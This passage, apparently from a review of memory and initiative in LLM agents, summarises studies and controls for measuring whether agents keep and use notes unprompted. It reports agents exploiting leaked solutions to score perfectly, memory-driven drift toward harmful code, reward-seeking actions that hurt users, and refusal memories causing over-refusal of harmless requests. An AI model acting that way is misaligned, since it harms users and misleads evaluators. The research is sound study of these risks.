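| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Six tasks in a row, no history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
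| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from practising with a long history, which alone reaches 41.3 per cent. Adding the sequence of tasks mainly reduces output tokens, by 21 to 41 per cent across the benchmarks. The trained model also ran more than twice as many tests of its repairs as the untrained one, so it was still checking its work. These results all come from a single model with 30 billion parameters.

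### Drift in conduct

An agent can also learn things its developers don't want it to learn. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty set-up left the official solutions in the project's hidden history. Agents found them during the early tasks and had a perfect score by the third task. Agents that started fresh each time never did this, because each reset erased the discovery.

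In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Memory can also teach an agent to seek good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past records linked an action to success, for example, records in which customers who got refunds were happy. Leading models then took that action where it hurt the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models acted unsafely in these cases. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the rate shows how easily models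 follow a bad pattern, not how often such patterns would arise.

They also let one service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A developer who tests an agent only at launch would miss a change like this.

Adding a sentence that told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals of harmful programs from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent and cut unsafe actions in the rating cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Both rates were still far from those of the agent without memory.

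In these experiments, the memory might have done harm just by making the prompt longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this. Their agents gathered experience from harmless tasks only, and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web tasks that succeeded:

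| | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the experience is responsible, and agents behaved worse as they retrieved more entries. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of harmless work show an agent how to finish a task but never when to decline one. Some of the new failures don't reflect a greater willingness to do harm. In up to 17 per cent of the web cases they examined, depending on the model, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, where formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the harmful task.

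Adding records of refusals to the memory made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. A finance agent with such a memory might turn down ordinary refunds as well as suspicious payments.

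## Separating an agent's own ability from its prompt and harness

Suppose the finance agent keeps excellent notes on the refunds table, and its system prompt contains the line "After every task, record what you learned and how you checked it". Measuring how much those notes help doesn't show whether the agent would write them without that line. INITIATIVE is about whether an agent reflects, takes notes or looks for information when nothing tells it to.

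*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) divides metacognition into initiation, reasoning and termination. On this view, a system could reason well about its own performance when something prompts it, yet never start doing so by itself.

Agents in Station, an environment for automated research, never have to start reflecting on their own. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), every mature agent must reflect on its work every 50 ticks of the environment's clock, and the software reminds any agent that is late. For the three turns of reflection, the software switches the agent's model to GPT-5.5 and tells it to play an outside human researcher reviewing the agent. The agents may well benefit from this, but a model other than their own may be doing the reflecting.

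### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether agents keep useful notes when they have a good reason to but haven't been told to. Most of its experiments use grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns an input grid into an output grid, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The agent sees an input grid and a label for the puzzle, and can either submit an answer or request a demonstration. If it submits an answer, it learns only whether the answer is right. A demonstration is another example of the same rule with its solution.

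Each wrong answer and each demonstration uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, with a limit of eight of each. A puzzle that the agent fails to solve counts as using the whole budget. An agent that succeeds after three demonstrations and one wrong answer has therefore used 4/16, or 25 per cent.

The agent meets 25 puzzles eight times each, in bursts separated by gaps. The input is new every time, so a stored answer is useless, but an agent that has stored the rule can answer at once for free. Every puzzle starts a new session. The agent is told that puzzles will return with new inputs, that messages from this session will not carry over to the next, and what everything costs. After the final verdict, it gets another turn in which it can save things, but in the basic version it is not asked to.

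Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with the same agent when they wipe its memory before every puzzle:

share learned = (wiped − actual) / (wiped − perfect)

Each term is an average share of the budget used. "Perfect" stands for an imaginary agent with perfect memory, which uses as much of the budget as the wiped agent the first time it sees a puzzle and none after that. The denominator is the learnable budget, the most that any memory could save. If the wiped agent uses 30 per cent, the perfect agent would use 5 and the real agent uses 20, the real agent scores 10/25, or 0.4. Unlike the normalised gain in Continual Learning Bench, this measure doesn't penalise the agent for the budget it has to use on first encounters.

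They ran GPT-6 Luna at three levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, all of which can store things between sessions. The table gives the lowest and highest savings across the three levels, in percentage points of the budget:

| Harness | No request to save | Asked to save anything useful | Told to keep one program per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −1.0 to −0.2 | 6.3 to 7.4 | 10.1 to 12.2 |
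| hermes-agent | −3.2 to 1.7 | −2.7 to 8.0 | 7.6 to 13.3 |
| openclaw | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 7.8 to 13.1 |

The best result without a request, 1.7 points, is worth about a quarter of one demonstration per puzzle. The request in the middle column is to save liberally. The instructions in the last column are much more specific: write the rule as a Python program, check it against the demonstrations, save it for that puzzle, and run it first when the puzzle returns. Agents learned 0.17 to 0.62 of the learnable budget with these instructions, but no measurable share in any harness without a request.

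The last column compares agents that had these instructions with wiped agents, which could keep nothing but had the same instructions. The instructions helped even the wiped agents, by as much as 7.2 points in openclaw, so without this comparison some of that benefit would have been mistaken for learning.

An agent that solves a returning puzzle with no demonstration and no wrong answer has almost certainly used something it kept. Without being asked, GPT-6 Luna did this on at most one of 175 returns in any run. With the full instructions, it did so on 46 to 80 per cent of returns in every harness. So it could write, test, store and find the programs, but it hardly ever did so on its own. Letta's *towards agents that learn* describes a similar pattern, in which models use context very well but don't reliably create lasting context for later tasks. Letta sells agent memory software, so it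 has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

### Where the knowledge was lost

In prime-agent, notes disappear when the session ends unless the agent marks them as global. The agent's instructions included this rule, but in 600 sessions it never wrote to its store after the verdict. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load in these runs, including one for reviewing notes. These failures can't fully explain why it never wrote, since the agent could still write to the store directly and did so in 52 to 83 per cent of sessions when asked.

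Asking an agent to save notes does little good if nothing leads it back to them. The agent in openclaw wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run when asked, many with a puzzle's label in their name. According to the surviving logs, it opened the right note on only one return across all three runs. When given the full instructions, which name the file and tell the agent to look there first, agents opened the right program on at least 75 per cent of returns.

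Retrieval worked in hermes-agent, which loaded a stored skill on almost every return. But most of what it had stored was general advice about how to approach a puzzle. If the finance agent opens a note that reads "Check the units before adding up amounts", the advice is sound, but the agent still has to find an invoice and compare it with a row, so the job takes as long as it did the first time. "Refund amounts are in cents" would save it the check. Even a specific rule can fail to save anything if it ends with a reminder to confirm it against a demonstration, because the agent then uses the demonstration that the note should have made unnecessary.

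The advice may even have hindered the agent. At low reasoning effort, the agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its stored skills and 15.4 times without them, and it bought more demonstrations. Lenton and colleagues suspect that advice about method helps only models that can act on it, though they haven't tested this. *Useful memories become faulty* also reports that abstract lessons can be worse than records of what happened. An agent that kept selected raw records did at least as well as every system that rewrote them into lessons. After one such system processed correct solutions, GPT-5.4 failed 54 per cent of the ARC-AGI problems it had previously solved without memory.

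GLM-5.3 Flash showed more initiative than GPT-6 Luna. In prime-agent, it wrote down a rule for each of the 25 puzzles without being asked. This is the case Lorica described, in which the harness seldom showed the agent the right rule. On the 40 returns when the harness did show it, the agent used 10.6 per cent of the budget and solved every puzzle. On the 114 returns when the harness left out a stored rule, the agent used 23.7 per cent, almost as much as with a wiped memory. The agent's overall savings alone would suggest that it had little initiative, because the harness usually left out the rules it had written.

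Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, saved nothing measurable even with the full instructions. When GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the notes and both models had the instructions, Qwen saved 34 per cent of what it would otherwise have spent on a final test with the same puzzles. When the researchers pasted all of GLM's files into Qwen's prompt, it saved 64 per cent. Qwen could use good notes, but it couldn't write them and often failed to look them up.

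These puzzles suit one kind of note unusually well, because each puzzle has a label and reappears with exactly the same rule. The harnesses were built for lessons that apply across unrelated jobs, so they might do better on office work. In Anthropic's database experiment, for example, Sonnet 5 usually read its notes without being told to. Stronger models may also need less help, as Lenton and colleagues acknowledge. But their one early result on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles shows the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro learned 0.04 of the learnable budget without a request, which is within the noise, and 0.66 with the full instructions.

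### Organising notes with and without a hint

An agent may take notes without being asked but arrange them badly. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called StructMemEval. A person with a notepad would solve its tasks by choosing a suitable layout, such as a family tree or a ledger of who owes what to whom. The agent reads a long series of messages, loses its conversation history after each one, and has to answer questions from its notes.

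In one task, a user has neighbours in Bali, moves to Montreal and later asks who their neighbours are. Without a hint about how to organise its notes, the agent made a file for each person and marked them all as neighbours. When the user moved, it changed only the user's address, so its answer included the people in Bali. With the hint, it listed neighbours by place and needed to change only one line after the move.

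Shutova and colleagues use such hints to separate two kinds of failure. If an agent fails alone but succeeds with the hint, they conclude that it could organise its notes but didn't recognise that it needed to. If it still fails, the problem lies in carrying out the plan. These are the results on 42 tasks about changing circumstances:

| Model | Memory system | No hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|
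| GPT-4o mini | Text files | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mem0 | 29% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text files | 64% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mem0 | 62% | 81% |

Both models are old, and Shutova and colleagues report that newer models follow hints better but still often fail to organise their notes without a hint. On the longest tasks, with no hint and notes in text files, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59 per cent across the four types of task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 50 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 27. The Claude models had one run each, so their exact order is unreliable.

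They also say that a hint matters more than the choice between the two memory systems. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table, but without hints GPT-4o mini did almost twice as well with text files as with Mem0.

Hints helped least with ledgers. DeepSeek V4 Flash got none of the longest ledger tasks right, with or without a hint. The agents recorded most payments correctly, but over hundreds of messages they skipped some, entered others twice and occasionally made up payments, such as one for a 15-euro sandwich. One such error usually makes the final balance wrong, even if the agent has laid out its ledger well.

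The hints contain much more than a reminder to be organised. The one for networks of relatives or colleagues runs to several pages. It specifies a file format, gives code that records each relationship in both directions, and sets out a search procedure step by step. Success with this hint shows only that a model can follow the procedure, whereas Shutova and colleagues take it to show that the model already knew the procedure and failed to think of it. A single line such as "Organise your notes so that you can answer questions later" would be a better test of whether the model already knew it. The plain request to save in Continual-ARC is closer to such a test, and it produced part of the benefit in some harnesses and almost none in others.

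### Metacognitive prompting

Researchers can also dictate the steps of self-monitoring themselves. Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, which takes a model through five stages:

1. It works out what the question means.
2. It makes a preliminary judgement.
3. It critically evaluates that judgement.
4. It decides on a final answer and explains it.
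5. It states how confident it is.

*Think²* (2026) objects that this procedure is the same for every task, so an easy question gets as much scrutiny as a hard one. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a doubtful answer should trigger a control decision, but the person who wrote the prompt has already made that decision. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) also notes that people design these prompts by hand, and describes the connection between such reasoning and full metacognition as in its early stages.

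If accuracy rises under a prompt like this, the model can do better when someone else directs the checking, but this doesn't show that it would start checking without being told. The rise may not even show that the self-assessment helped, because the prompt also makes the model write more and gives it a second chance to answer. A fair comparison would ask for a second attempt of similar length with no evaluation in between. In a small test of this kind by Cao and colleagues, random retries did nearly as well as retries guided by the model's confidence. The fifth stage can't improve the answer, because the model has already given it. A stated confidence is useful only if the model, the harness or a person acts on it.

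### Six controls and what each one rules out

A good result with one prompt and one harness has several possible explanations. Each of the following controls tests one of them:

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The agent reflects or takes notes only because somebody told it to |
| Reword the instruction | The result depends on one phrasing, or the phrasing gives away part of the solution |
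| Wipe the memory but keep the instruction | The model could do the tasks anyway, or the instruction helps without any memory |
| Supply notes from another stream of tasks | Any notes would help, for example by showing a useful format |
| Run the same model in several harnesses | One harness does the work for the model, or prevents it |
| Use an unseen environment | The model learned a routine for this kind of task in training |

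Removing the instruction is hard because a harness has its own instructions. For instance, the system prompt in hermes-agent requires the agent to load any skill that matches the task, and a background process writes many of the skills. Researchers therefore have to read everything the model sees, including tool descriptions. They should still tell the agent that similar tasks will return, as Lenton and colleagues did, because an agent that doesn't know this may sensibly decide to write nothing.

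Notes from another stream serve as a control, somewhat like a placebo. If the finance agent does equally well with notes about a hospital's database, its own notes can't have helped by recording facts about refunds. Its own notes may still be useful, since advice like "compare one row with a known record" applies to both databases. Continual-ARC has a similar test, where agents keep their notes but face 100 puzzles they have never seen. GPT-6 Luna's notes saved nothing there beyond what chance could explain, even when it had been told what to keep.

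Wiping an agent's memory also separates what the harness contributes from what the agent remembers. On levels adapted from the ARC-AGI-3 games, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8 per cent on its own and 65.8 per cent in the prime-agent harness. It still solved 65.8 per cent when prime-agent's memory was wiped before every level. The harness therefore helped by giving the model a better way to play, and notes from earlier levels added nothing.

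Unseen environments are useful because developers may train a model to take notes in ordinary office or coding tasks. Some rules in the original ARC-AGI-3 games also change between levels without notice. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that cleared one level using a theory of "pushable boxes", then failed the next because it kept applying the same theory. An agent has to recognise by itself that it needs to recheck its theory at that point.

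### Putting the controls together

A developer could combine these controls by running the finance agent on the same set of database questions under five conditions. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory, no instruction | 0.40 |
| No memory, told to keep and use notes | 0.40 |
| Memory, no instruction | 0.42 |
| Memory, told to keep and use notes | 0.60 |
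| Notes from another stream, told to use them | 0.40 |

Memory adds 0.20 to the score with the instruction but only 0.02 without it, so the agent's own initiative supplies a tenth of the gain. The agent has the ability but seldom uses it unprompted. The instruction has no effect by itself, since the agent without memory scores 0.40 either way. The last row, which uses notes from another stream, shows that the benefit comes from what the agent learned about this database. If those notes had raised the score to 0.50, half the gain would have come from general advice or from the mere presence of notes.

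The developer should then repeat the main comparison with two or three other wordings, in a second harness, and in an environment that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the score without an instruction rises from 0.42 to 0.55 in the second harness, it is likely that either the first harness hid the agent's notes or the second contains an instruction that the developer overlooked. Reading the notes and logs can show which explanation is right, and whether the agent wrote nothing, wrote something useless, or wrote a good note and never opened it.

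Detecting a difference as small as 0.02 takes a lot of data. With 200 independent questions per condition, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 0.4 is about 0.05, so 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take nearly 5,000 questions per condition. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the number needed, but a developer with a few hundred questions can usually conclude only that initiative contributes little, not that it contributes exactly a tenth.

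### Judging the model or the whole system

People disagree about whether such tests should assess the model or the whole system. One argument for assessing the whole system is that a model with frozen weights can't carry anything from one session to the next without a harness, so it makes no sense to ask how well the model alone learns across sessions. The forum post *implications of continual learning for llm agents* calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, and lists memory banks, tools and surrounding software among the things people already try to update. Another argument is that customers buy and use whole systems and care mainly about the results.

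An agent's own ability can also be hard to separate from its prompt and harness. In Karten's Continual Harness, the model writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt while it works. After a few hours, the model has written part of the harness, and removing that part would remove some of what the model had learned.

The argument for assessing the model itself is that a harness may contain its designers' solution to one kind of task, which is why ARC Prize keeps scores from specialised harnesses off its official leaderboard. In Continual-ARC, for example, Lenton and colleagues wrote a harness that automatically stores a tested program for every grid puzzle and runs it when the puzzle returns. With GPT-6 Luna, this harness learned 0.49 to 0.62 of the learnable budget, as much as any system they tested. They then adapted it to the ARC-AGI-3 levels, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8 per cent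 of them both with the harness and without it. This was a pilot with a single run, but anyone who had credited the earlier result to the model's ability to learn would have predicted the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly.

Whether to test the model or the complete system depends on the decision the result will inform. A finance team choosing software should test the complete system on the team's own accounts. A developer who wants to put the same model into a new product needs to know which abilities stay with the model when the harness changes, as does a regulator who wants to know what the model might do in that product. For them, a score for "GPT-6 Luna" is incomplete if it doesn't name the harness or comes from only one harness.

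### Whether an ability that needs a prompt is less real

A sceptic could say that an agent which takes notes only when told to has little or no metacognition, because the person who wrote the prompt did the metacognitive part by recognising that the task would return, deciding what was worth keeping and thinking of checking it. This objection is strong when the prompt is a detailed procedure, as in StructMemEval or the full instructions in Continual-ARC.

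A prompt can't give a model abilities that it doesn't have. GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B received the same instructions about programs in the same harness. On the final test with familiar puzzles, memory cut GLM's spending by 74 per cent and Qwen's by 3 per cent, which is within the noise. The instructions alone can't explain that difference. People often need prompts too. An accountant who reconciles every account only because a checklist requires it still knows how to reconcile accounts. The shorter and more general the prompt, the more of the result is due to the model. In Anthropic's experiment, one sentence telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes and test its guesses nearly doubled its score, and a sentence that short contains very little of the solution.

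Comparing an agent's behaviour under two prompts that are identical except that one asks for notes shows how much the agent depends on being asked. This holds despite the objection that prompted and spontaneous behaviour can't be clearly distinguished. A language model does nothing without some prompt, and training has shaped how it responds to every prompt. An agent that takes notes without being asked may be responding to the description of its memory tool, or repeating a habit that its developers rewarded. This is a good reason to treat INITIATIVE as a matter of degree.

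Training can turn a prompted behaviour into an unprompted one. Lenton and colleagues had GLM-5.3 Flash read a page of playing rules and respond to situations that Qwen3.5-9B had reached. They then trained Qwen to imitate those responses without showing it the page. Before training, Qwen answered 35 per cent of unseen puzzles without first requesting a demonstration. This fell to 5 per cent with the page in its prompt, and to zero after training. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of 100 unseen puzzles, compared with 22 to 33 for the untrained model with the page and 13 to 26 without it. Some of this improvement came from learning to write commands that the harness could read, which the untrained model often failed to do.

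The trained model now looks for information without being told to, so it passes the test for INITIATIVE on these puzzles. The habit should count even though it came from training, since people also learn from teachers to check their work. But the habit may be limited to grid puzzles. Nobody has tested whether the same model would look for an invoice before reporting a total from an unfamiliar database.
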